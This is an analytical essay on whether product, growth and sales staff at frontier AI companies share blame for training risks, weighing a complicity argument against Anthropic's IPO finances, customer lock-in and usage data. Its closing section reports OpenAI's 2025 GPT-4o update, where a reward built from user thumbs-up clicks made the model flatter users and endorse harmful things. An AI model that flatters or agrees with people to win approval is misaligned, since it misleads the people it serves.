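# Are product, growth and sales staff at frontier AI companies complicit in the risks of the training their revenue funds?

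## Commercial staff at AI companies and the charge of complicity

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees, here called capabilities staff, are researchers and engineers whose work makes the models more capable. Many others are commercial staff, who work in product, growth, sales, marketing or partnerships. Their job is to get people to use and pay for existing models, and they take no part in training runs. The money they bring in helps pay for frontier training, meaning the research and training runs that produce the next, more capable models.

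Some people think that the way companies now train frontier models exposes everyone to a risk that nobody has the right to impose. If they are right, the researchers who design training runs bear some blame. It is less clear whether the staff who sell subscriptions do too, and how much.

The risks at issue are large-scale. One is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a capable model to build a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, where AI systems act in ways nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. The companies acknowledge both risks, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October 2026 that AI could lead to new bioweapons and could develop beyond human understanding and control. A further worry is that faster training leaves everyone less time to prepare. This matters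 for complicity because a person can add to that danger just by speeding up training, without putting anything dangerous into a model. Experts disagree widely about how large these risks are.

### What the jobs consist of

Job postings list duties, and nobody's diary matches a posting exactly, but they give a fair idea of how the week goes.

In *Enterprise Account Executive, Tech* (2026), Anthropic seeks a seller to manage the whole sales cycle, from the first unsolicited approach to the customer's launch. The seller finds the right people inside large firms, explains language models to them, negotiates custom contracts with several parties, and keeps enough deals moving to meet a revenue quota. The seller also tells the colleagues who plan the product what customers want.

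A growth lead works on many customers at once. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Self-Serve Business Growth Lead*, an undated posting, covers businesses that sign up without talking to a salesperson. The lead tries to get them to start using products such as Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), keep using them, bring in more colleagues and pay more. The lead is responsible for the growth targets, runs experiments on the product, and works out with the sales teams how to move growing accounts up to the enterprise tier. A second growth role, OpenAI's *Growth - Lifecycle Lead*, does not require coding experience. This lead uses emails, push notifications and messages inside the product to help new users get started, keep active ones and win back those who have stopped using it, and tests the messages with holdouts, groups of users who deliberately get no message.

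Product managers usually act as the link between customers and engineers. Anthropic, for example, wants a product manager for its coding tool Claude Code who will learn what enterprise customers require and build the features that "unlock adoption". In business software, such features often include permissions, audit logs and billing controls, none of which make the underlying model more capable.

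By comparison, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* works on the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The engineer experiments with the model's architecture, how the data is processed, and optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the model as it learns. Sample projects include comparing how efficiently different versions of the Transformer (the standard design for language models) use computing power, and spreading a training job over thousands of chips. If a project like this succeeds, it makes the next model better or cheaper to train, and this doesn't depend on any customer.

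Product managers fall into both groups. Whoever is hired for Anthropic's *Product Management, Research* (2026) will work with researchers to "define, improve, and ship model capabilities". In Anthropic's *Product Manager, Claude Code Model Performance* (2026), the manager decides what counts as ready for launch, builds tests of coding performance, reads transcripts to find out what the model can't yet do, and uses that evidence to influence how researchers develop it. Both jobs have commercial titles but involve a fair amount of capabilities work, so what someone does each day is a better guide than their title. The hard cases for a theory of complicity are sellers, growth leads and ordinary product managers, who are connected to the training mostly through money, users and demand.

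### What complicity is

People use the word "complicit" loosely, sometimes for anyone who is near a wrong and doesn't object. Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define the term more narrowly in a book. Their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing.

They define complicity as "a secondary contribution of a causal (or potentially causal) sort" to a wrong that somebody else commits. This excludes people who literally cooperate in a wrong. Such people are more than complicit because they are co-principals, who commit the wrong together and each bear full responsibility for what comes of it. The definition also excludes people whose involvement is causally inert, who are less than complicit. Pardoning a wrong that lies wholly in the past may be an example,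 as may some cases of deliberately looking away.

Here the "somebody else" in the definition (the principal) is the company, acting through the leaders who decide what to train, at what scale and how soon. A chief executive who orders a training run isn't complicit in it, because the act is the chief executive's own. An office manager who privately cheers the new model on contributes nothing to it by cheering. If the charge is sound, a seller falls between these two, because she supplies something the training needs but doesn't make the decision to train. Since the definition includes potentially causal contributions, a growth campaign that could have brought in a great deal of money but failed might still count. Complicity also comes in degrees, which depend among other things on how close the contribution is to the wrong and how easily someone could undo it.

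Complicity requires a wrong committed by another agent. Causal responsibility is much broader, so a utility that supplies a data centre with electricity is among the causes of a training run even if nobody has done anything wrong.

Blame is a judgement on the person who contributed to a wrong. She may escape blame if she had no way of knowing about the wrong, had no real choice, or had good enough reasons to go ahead. To allow for such reasons, philosophers call a person *pro tanto* blameworthy when she is blameworthy as far as one consideration goes, though other reasons may still justify what she did.

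Criminal law generally requires a crime before anyone can be an accomplice to it, whereas the moral charge of complicity does not. A person who sells software subscriptions for a company that trains its models lawfully has not assisted a crime.

### The argument

In the case against commercial staff, "lock-in" means whatever makes it hard or expensive for a user or customer to switch to another supplier. "Release pressure" means commercial reasons to release a model sooner, or with less testing, than is prudent.

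1. Training ever more capable models under present conditions imposes a wrongful risk on other people.
2. Revenue, lock-in and release pressure finance that training or speed it up.
3. Whoever produces the revenue, the lock-in or the release pressure contributes to the training.
4. Commercial staff produce these things freely, and they know enough about what they are contributing to.
5. Nothing justifies their part in it.

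Therefore commercial staff are blameworthy, to some degree, for their part in imposing the risk.

The wrong in premise 1 is imposing a risk, whether or not a disaster follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he drove past. So the fact that no catastrophe has happened doesn't answer the charge. The premise includes "under present conditions" because many critics object to companies competing to build powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, rather than to powerful AI as such. If those conditions changed, premise 1 might become false. Anyone who thinks it is already false can reject the charge of complicity at this point, because there would be no wrong to be complicit in.

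Premise 2 is a factual claim about company accounts and about how launches and customers affect the pace of work, so it could be true of one company and false of another.

Premise 3 is probably the most contestable of the five, although it looks like a truism. Paying customers also produce revenue. If producing revenue is enough for contributing, the charge applies to everyone with a subscription, and most people will take that as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain what distinguishes an employee whose job is to bring in revenue from the customers who provide it, or accept that those customers are also complicit, perhaps very slightly.

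A reader can also accept only some of the premises. The first three together imply that commercial staff contribute to a wrong someone else commits, which is complicity on Lepora and Goodin's definition. Adding premise 4 implies that the staff are *pro tanto* blameworthy, but premise 5 is needed to conclude that they are blameworthy all things considered. Someone who rejects premise 5 can therefore consistently hold that a seller is complicit and that she was right to take the job. The conclusion also leaves the amount open, since "to some degree" covers both a trivial share and a grave one.

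### Who has made the case

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, makes a similar argument. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) says that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed progress towards very powerful general AI, which leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. It says researchers and engineers do this directly, while others do it indirectly by promoting products, attracting investors or just making the company more successful.

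80,000 Hours lists business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations jobs alongside the research and engineering that make models more powerful. It advises against all of these jobs unless you trust the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome about them being a force for good". This exception fits its view that protecting powerful systems from theft probably does good even at an irresponsible company, whereas the value of a communications job depends heavily on the company. Sales looks much more like communications than security in this respect.

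80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds up AI progress the most, and that building applications contributes less directly. But good products, it adds, attract investment that companies can put into faster fundamental progress, which is a large part of premise 2. It also accepts that speed might occasionally reduce risk, for instance if an unusually responsible company got ahead of careless ones, so it treats "don't accelerate" as a reasonable rule of thumb with exceptions.

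A common excuse is that if you turn the job down, someone else will take it. 80,000 Hours replies that the person who got the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. It adds that there is a strong common-sense moral case for not doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done anyway. This second point is about the closest the advice comes to complicity. Most of the rest concerns the effects of taking a job, which is a separate question from whether a person who chose badly deserves blame. The advice is also a judgement, informed by three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as having expertise. 80,000 Hours does not estimate how much any particular sales or marketing job speeds up training.

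Remmelt Ellen, who wants society to restrict AI companies, accused 80,000 Hours of advertising jobs it told people to be careful about. In the discussion under his post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), he complained that the charity's job board still listed roles that help these companies "scale commercially". When he had raised the matter privately nine months earlier, the charity had taken down one software engineering job, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had, and had otherwise changed little. Ellen's examples were a product research engineer, a prompt engineer, IT support and a senior software engineer. None of these jobs is in sales or marketing, so his objection applies to sales staff only by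 extension, through what he thought such work does for a company's growth. Readers could click straight through to apply for jobs that the board described as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, and he reckoned that more than half of those readers knew little about the case against working at these companies.

A staff member signing as Benjamin replied publicly that working at the companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. He said the board listed only roles that fitted the considerations in the charity's article. Ellen asked him to consider that he might be wrong, arguing that although some people would gain skills and connections, the charity was helping the companies grow commercially and indirectly supporting capabilities research. Ellen suggested that each listing should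 at least link to the article's section on reducing the downsides, just above the application button. The revised article omits some of the sentences Ellen attacked, and it clearly discourages readers from taking business, product and sales roles.

Benjamin did not deny in that reply that the jobs help the companies grow. He defended them as career steps, so the disagreement is about premise 5. On this view, even if the contribution is real, it may be worth making because of what the person learns and does next. This gives some defence to a person who plans to use the experience in safety or policy work, but very little to a seller who likes selling and plans to stay.

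## How sales revenue pays for training

Premise 2 of the argument claims, in part, that revenue from customers finances frontier training. This became easier to check when Anthropic published a prospectus with its accounts and largest contracts, which it had to do before first selling shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus leaves little doubt that Anthropic needs its customers' money to keep training at anything like the planned scale. It is much less clear how much one extra deal adds to training, and over the next few months the deal may add nothing.

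Money gets from a customer to a training run in three main ways. In the simplest, the company spends part of the customer's payment on serving (running the finished model for that customer) and some of the rest on compute (chips, data centres and power) for the next model.

Revenue also helps a company raise capital. Investors pay more for a stake in a company whose sales are growing, and the company can spend their money on training long before customers have paid it that much.

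Long compute contracts also let a company commit revenue from sales it may not have made yet. If it expects a lot of revenue in 2029, it can promise now to pay for data centre capacity that year, and a supplier will build the capacity because of that promise.

These three routes overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice. Someone who buys shares is paying for a share of the profits on future sales, and the company may be relying on the same sales to pay its compute bills.

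### A $1 million sale

Suppose a seller at Anthropic closed a $1 million deal at the start of 2026, and the customer used and paid for all of it by the end of June. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.29 billion. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, of which at most $2.38 billion was for serving paying customers.

Anthropic doesn't publish what it spends on training. The $5.93 billion in the table below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which subtracts serving costs and a generous allowance for free use of Claude from the total compute bill. The remainder covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The figure for partner fees, sales and marketing comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Most of it is the cut that cloud companies and other partners keep when they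 resell Claude.

| Where the money went, first half of 2026 | Whole company | Per $1 million of revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | $146,000 | Company accounts |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | $3.2 billion | $196,000 | Company accounts, rounded |
| Free access to Claude | up to $0.64 billion | up to $39,000 | Journalist's estimate |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion or more | $364,000 or more | Journalist's estimate |
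| All other operating costs, such as pay | about $4.8 billion | about $300,000 | Subtraction |
| Total | $16.98 billion | about $1,040,000 | Revenue plus operating loss |

The total is more than $1 million because Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. The $80.7 billion loss in most headlines includes about $72.4 billion that Anthropic didn't spend. That part was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares) and similar instruments, which became more valuable as Anthropic did.

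The $364,000 only approximates the cost of frontier training. It includes safety research and Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, but leaves out the researchers' salaries, which are included in the line below. The true figure could be higher or lower.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the first half of 2025. Revenue was only $1.16 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost $1.20 billion, or about $1.03 million for every $1 million of sales. Serving took about $880,000 of each $1 million, and only about $20,000 was left after partner fees and marketing, so the money for training came from investors, not sales. Over the whole of 2025, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi.

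In early 2025, a seller at Anthropic could have correctly said that her deals barely covered their own costs, leaving almost no money for training. That was no longer true by the first half of 2026, when about $660,000 of each $1 million in revenue remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, and could help pay for training.

### Why $364,000 is not what one more sale adds

The $364,000 is an average, calculated by spreading Anthropic's spending on training and other costs evenly over its revenue. That may be a fair way to divide the spending, but it doesn't measure how much less training there would have been if the seller had lost the deal, which economists call the marginal effect. The two can differ widely, since on the 2025 figures the average was larger than the sale itself.

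The marginal effect may be small at present, partly because Anthropic has plenty of money. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime, as thezvi notes from the filing, and it still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would pay for eleven years of training, research and internal use at the rate of the first half of 2026. It would cover fewer years if this spending keeps rising, as it probably will, having grown about fivefold in a year. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the interest alone came to more than $1 billion in six months. It seems very unlikely that anyone there cancels an experiment because a $1 million deal fell through.

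The chips take time to arrive, too. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so between May and November 2025 it must have ordered most of the capacity it was running in November 2026. It told investors in the filing that its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". A customer who signs today can't change last year's orders. If demand exceeds supply, Anthropic can rent more capacity at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit.

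Chips are scarce, and Anthropic reports that customers consistently want more compute than it has. It runs serving, research and training on one shared pool of chips. To serve a large new customer, Anthropic might slow down or limit its existing customers, in which case the new revenue partly replaces old revenue. It might rent extra chips at a higher price. Or it might take chips away from researchers, in which case the sale temporarily slows training. Nobody outside the company knows how often each of these happens, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the pool.

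Even in that last case, the loss to training is modest. At the average cost of serving, a $1 million deal would take about $146,000 worth of compute away from research. Chips bought with the cash from the deal would take a year or more to arrive, so the sale could slightly hold back this year's model and help pay for a bigger one later.

Sometimes money isn't what limits training. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promising at the opening of trading on 19 November that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. If he keeps that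 promise, there will be periods when extra revenue goes unspent. But it is only a promise, and he made it on a day when the company had good reason to sound both safe and successful.

The amount could be higher than $364,000. The last $1 million of revenue in a year doesn't need to pay for the head office, because earlier revenue has already done so. In principle, most of the $660,000 left after serving, partner fees and marketing could eventually go into compute. A direct sale leaves even more, because it avoids the fee that cloud marketplaces keep on each sale. Those marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

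### Compute that future customers must pay for

The $131.7 billion looks much less comfortable against the bills still to come. In October, journalists added up the compute deals described in Anthropic's first public filing. Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion, and Muppidi and Hirsch, writing for the New York Times, also got up to $807 billion. In November, Anthropic gave its own total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, and that further deals with no fixed amount are worth perhaps $150 billion to $175 billion.

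Anthropic's November share sales brought in about $117.6 billion before fees. Added to the June cash, that makes roughly $249 billion, which leaves about $650 billion of the commitments unfunded. Anthropic can also draw on a $15 billion bank credit line and up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but if it used all of that it would still be about $560 billion short. It could raise more capital, but investors would want to see revenue first. So most of the money has to come, directly or indirectly, from people who buy Claude between now and the 2030s.

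Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October. Subtracting partner fees and marketing at the rate of the first half of 2026 leaves about $65 billion, a little less than the $70.7 billion due in the next year alone. Anthropic also has some 5,300 employees to pay. It has the cash to cover the gap, or sales may grow enough to close it.

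Anthropic must pay under many of these contracts whether or not it uses the compute. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* lists the minimums from the final prospectus: at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, about $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, and $47.2 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Lenders finance some of the other deals. Hindustan Times explains that a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these arrangements raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

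Lenders presumably wouldn't offer those terms to a tenant without customers. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers depend on outside finance, and that the capacity may arrive late or not at all if that finance becomes unavailable or more expensive. A good sales record probably makes lenders more willing to pay for the chips, before the company has spent any of the revenue.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast early in 2026 that if he planned for revenue to grow tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". He therefore has a strong reason to order only as much compute as he expects customers to pay for, and strong sales let him order more. The orders have grown along with revenue. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which leave out equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the end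 of June 2026. That doesn't prove that sales caused the orders, since both may reflect better models and general optimism about AI. But given Amodei's warning, it would be surprising if sales played no part.

Once Anthropic has signed a contract for chips that it can't cancel, current sales matter less, because the chips arrive on schedule however the sales team is doing. Something like this may have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by about $5.4 billion from the second quarter, to $16.96 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million, so costs must have risen by nearly $7 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes an additional $5 billion to computing. Weak sales could even leave more chips free for training, because Anthropic would have to pay for them anyway,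 but it couldn't keep that up for long.

Other contracts can be ended early. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. If sales over the winter are poor, leaving would be an obvious way to save about $37 billion a year. If they are good, Anthropic will probably keep the chips. Revenue that winter may therefore affect training more than the same revenue would have in the summer of 2026.

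### What investors pay for revenue

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. Khaleej Times values the company at that price at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares promised but not yet issued, such as staff options. Counting only issued shares gives about $1.1 trillion. With run-rate revenue of $81 billion, the valuation is about $18.50 for each dollar of yearly revenue, or $13.60 if only issued shares are counted.

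A customer worth $1 million a year may add $18.5 million to Anthropic's valuation, but Anthropic can spend hardly any of that increase. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and most of the shares belong to people who held them before the valuation rose. The company gets cash from a higher valuation only when it sells new shares.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.10 billion new shares to the public for about $91.6 billion and another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google and Nvidia. The total is the $117.6 billion mentioned above, or about $1.45 for each dollar of run-rate revenue. The seven founders also sold about 23.6 million of their own shares in the offering. The nearly $2 billion from those shares went to the founders and not to the company, as Anthropic had told buyers in its *Amendment No. 3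 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97.17. Anyone who had bought at $83 and held on was about $14 a share better off at the close, but Anthropic received none of that gain. A higher share price helps the company later, because it can raise the same sum by selling a smaller stake and pay its staff with fewer shares.

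The $1.45 is also an average, and an unreliable one, because investors change their minds for reasons that have little to do with sales. According to The Paypers, likely buyers thought in early October that Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion, but lowered that to $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. After the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% on 5 November, the valuation under discussion dropped to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. Yet Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown by $10 billion in October.

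By November, investors were also paying less for each dollar of revenue than they had in the spring. In May 2026 private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, when its run-rate was about $47 billion. That is around $20.50 per dollar of revenue, somewhat more than the diluted figure in November. Investors seem to have been paying largely for future growth and treating current revenue as evidence of it. They were also paying for the models. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, said he expected most of the value to go to "whoever is at the frontier". On that view, the researchers who keep Anthropic's models ahead helped sell the shares at least as much as the sales team did.

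A $1 million customer adds about one part in 81,000 to Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate, too little for any investor to notice. But without the combined work of the sales, growth and product teams, Anthropic would not have that run-rate to show investors.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI is privately held, so outsiders know less about its finances, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which means OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Like Anthropic in early 2025, it relied on capital to cover the difference, so any help its sales staff gave to training that year came mainly from making OpenAI attractive to investors.

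Reports of OpenAI's 2026 revenue conflict. An unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors in October that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. In late September, Axios had reported, also citing unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was already close to $70 billion. The two reports may use different measures. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times the lower revenue figure and just under 18 times the higher one. The revenue figures are too uncertain to repeat the Anthropic calculation for OpenAI with any confidence.

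Google and Meta are in a different position because both earn enormous sums from advertising. Google could train its next Gemini model even if nobody paid for the current one, so someone who sells Gemini subscriptions has a much weaker financial link to training than someone in the same job at Anthropic.

Even Google and Meta don't pay for everything out of current profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, and in October Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion from investors. The people who supply the extra money presumably want some sign that AI will earn it back, and paying customers are the most obvious sign.

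If funding training is enough to make someone complicit, the charge also applies to the people who sell Google's search advertisements. They arguably do more to finance Gemini than the people who sell it. They help to finance Claude too, because Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and bought about $10 billion of the shares in the private sale. Meta helps to finance Claude as one of Anthropic's largest customers.

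### When an extra sale enlarges training

The $1 million deal leads to more training at Anthropic only if it adds to the company's total revenue. It adds nothing if the customer would have signed up anyway, or if serving this customer means turning away another who would have paid as much. The second case is a real possibility while chips are short. Even then, having to turn customers away gives executives a reason to order more compute for later.

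For sales revenue to fund training, somebody also has to act on the money or the expectation of it. Anthropic's executives might order more compute, or keep the SpaceXAI contract when they would otherwise have dropped it. Investors might pay more for new shares. The company then has to use at least part of the compute for training. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of its compute went to training, research and internal use, but a company with many more customers might need to use a larger share to serve them.

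In late 2026 these conditions mostly do not hold in the short run, because Anthropic has more cash than it can quickly spend on chips and chose this year's capacity last year. The conditions are much more likely to hold over several years, as the big contracts fall due and the cash runs down, particularly if the customer stays and spends more.

A sale can increase training at one company without increasing frontier training overall. If the customer would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, the sale may only move money from one training budget to another. A sale adds more to the total if the customer would otherwise have bought no AI, or used a cheap model from a company that does no frontier training.

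AI companies order compute by the billion dollars, so a $1 million deal will usually make no difference to how much they buy. But suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic orders compute in blocks of $1 billion, and that a $1 million deal has one chance in a thousand of tipping it into buying another block. The expected effect of the deal is then $1 million of compute. The accounts can't show whether a small chance of a large effect makes someone a contributor in the moral sense.

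## User lock-in, usage data and pressure to release

Commercial staff can also help frontier training in ways the financial accounts don't record. A feature that makes customers reluctant to leave may let the company order more chips. Users' conversations and ratings may go into training the next model, and a launch that sells well may make executives impatient for another. The evidence for these effects is patchier than the evidence about money.

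### What keeps customers from leaving

A chatbot with saved memory keeps notes on a user's job, family and preferences and uses them in later conversations. If she moves to a rival, she has to provide that information again. A product manager decides what the chatbot remembers and whether memory starts switched on. Switching is probably only a modest inconvenience, though, because the user can ask the chatbot to write out what it has saved about her and paste the answer into a competitor.

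Workflow integration probably matters more to firms. A firm that connects Claude to its code, files and customer records also has to write instructions for the model, test it, train employees and satisfy its own lawyers and security team. Switching means repeating much of that work. Product managers build the connections, and sellers help customers with the rest. Some firms reduce this lock-in by using software that can send a request to any of several companies' models, so switching may take little more than changing a setting.

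In a volume contract, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount over a year or more, usually in return for a discount. Unlike memory or habit, the contract that the seller negotiates creates a legal obligation.

User lock-in can affect training because companies order compute years ahead, and more secure revenue can let them order more even if expected sales stay the same. Suppose a company forecasts $10 billion of revenue in 2029 but fears that customers worth half of that could leave. Promising its suppliers much more than $5 billion would be rash. If contracts and habit make it confident of keeping at least $8 billion, it can promise $8 billion, even though its forecast is still $10 billion.

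Anthropic's net revenue retention rate was about 900% in September 2026. This rate compares what the customers a company had a year earlier pay now with what they paid then, excluding new customers. According to The Indian Express, a group that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now be spending about $900, even after allowing for customers who cut back or left.

This rate measures growth much more than loyalty. If ten customers each spent $10 last year, and nine have since left while the tenth now spends $900, the rate is still 900%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has lost customers on that scale, but the figure doesn't show how many it has lost, or whether those who stayed would find it hard to leave. A firm might spend nine times as much because Claude got better at writing code.

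Fewer of these customers are bound by contracts than readers might infer from the 900% figure. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage. Some large customers have agreed to minimum spending, but others can cut their bills by using Claude less. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* reports Anthropic's warning that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending. Losing one would reduce revenue substantially, since the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. Their share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, although each of the five was spending more than ever.

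Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that some customers have already cut back because of the cost, and it advises clients to resist long contracts to avoid lock-in. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

Customers also seem to follow the best model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter came from models less than six months old, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. The 80% includes existing customers who upgraded, so it doesn't measure how many switch suppliers. But Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, and thezvi blames this largely on models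 that compared badly with rivals'. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic still had to show that users would pick one company and stay.

On this evidence, lock-in is fairly weak so far, and Anthropic's huge compute orders probably depend more on expected growth than on locked-in customers. Stronger lock-in might even reduce the pressure to release, because a company whose customers can't easily leave would lose fewer of them if its next model came out three months late.

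### Conversations and ratings as training data

A company can add selected user conversations to its training data, so that the next model learns from real requests and from answers that worked. It can also use ratings in reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model towards answers that score well. If the scoring system uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the people who click help decide how the next version behaves.

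Users have some say in whether companies train on their data. Under its terms in 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, unless the user switched this off. Anthropic moved closer to that policy in August 2025, when it asked people with personal Claude accounts, including those using Claude Code, to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, with the switch already set to "on". If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Even after a user opts out, either company can train on a conversation if the user rates an answer in it. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default.

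Because of that exclusion, someone who sells enterprise contracts to businesses, Anthropic's biggest customers, may bring in millions of dollars but almost no training data. A growth lead for a free consumer app may bring in a lot of training data but little revenue. The companies don't publish how much this data improves their models, so nobody outside them knows how much it is worth.

Some product decisions about data are also decisions about training. A product manager who puts a thumbs-up button under each answer so that her team can spot faults is doing ordinary product work, but if she decides that the clicks should help set the reward used in training, she is helping to train the model, whatever her department. Less clear cases include choosing the default for the setting that allows training on users' data, or wording the question so that more people agree. Someone who does either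 to get more training data is doing capabilities work, at least in that task.

The effect of usage data also depends on what the model learns from it. Records of coding sessions that show whether a program passed its tests could plausibly make the next model a better programmer. Clicks on chatty answers are more likely to change the model's manner, sometimes for the worse.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

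The best-known complaint about commercial pressure came from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike was well placed to know, but he was describing one company two and a half years ago, and he didn't name a product that OpenAI had released too soon.

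On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly to give it a more intuitive personality. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* notes that the model also endorsed harmful things. OpenAI later published an account of what went wrong.

One cause was the ratings described above. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI saying it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." People tend to click thumbs-up on answers that please them, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on the clicks became more pleasing. Saved memory worsened the effect in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

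OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before the launch. Automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version, leave the rest on the old one and compare the results. Interconnects says these tests measured how long people spent with the model and how they rated its answers. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

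Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, their concern was more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that round of testing. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the launch, although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI launched anyway, "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" (quoted in FXStreet, 2025), and later admitted that this was the wrong call. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated and A/B tests overrule the experts' impressions. In defence of whoever made the decision, OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check, according to Interconnects, and vague unease from a few testers is easy to discount when nearly everything else looks fine.

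Within days, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) as a temporary fix (Willison, 2025). Three days after the launch, it began putting users back on an earlier version. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction in future.

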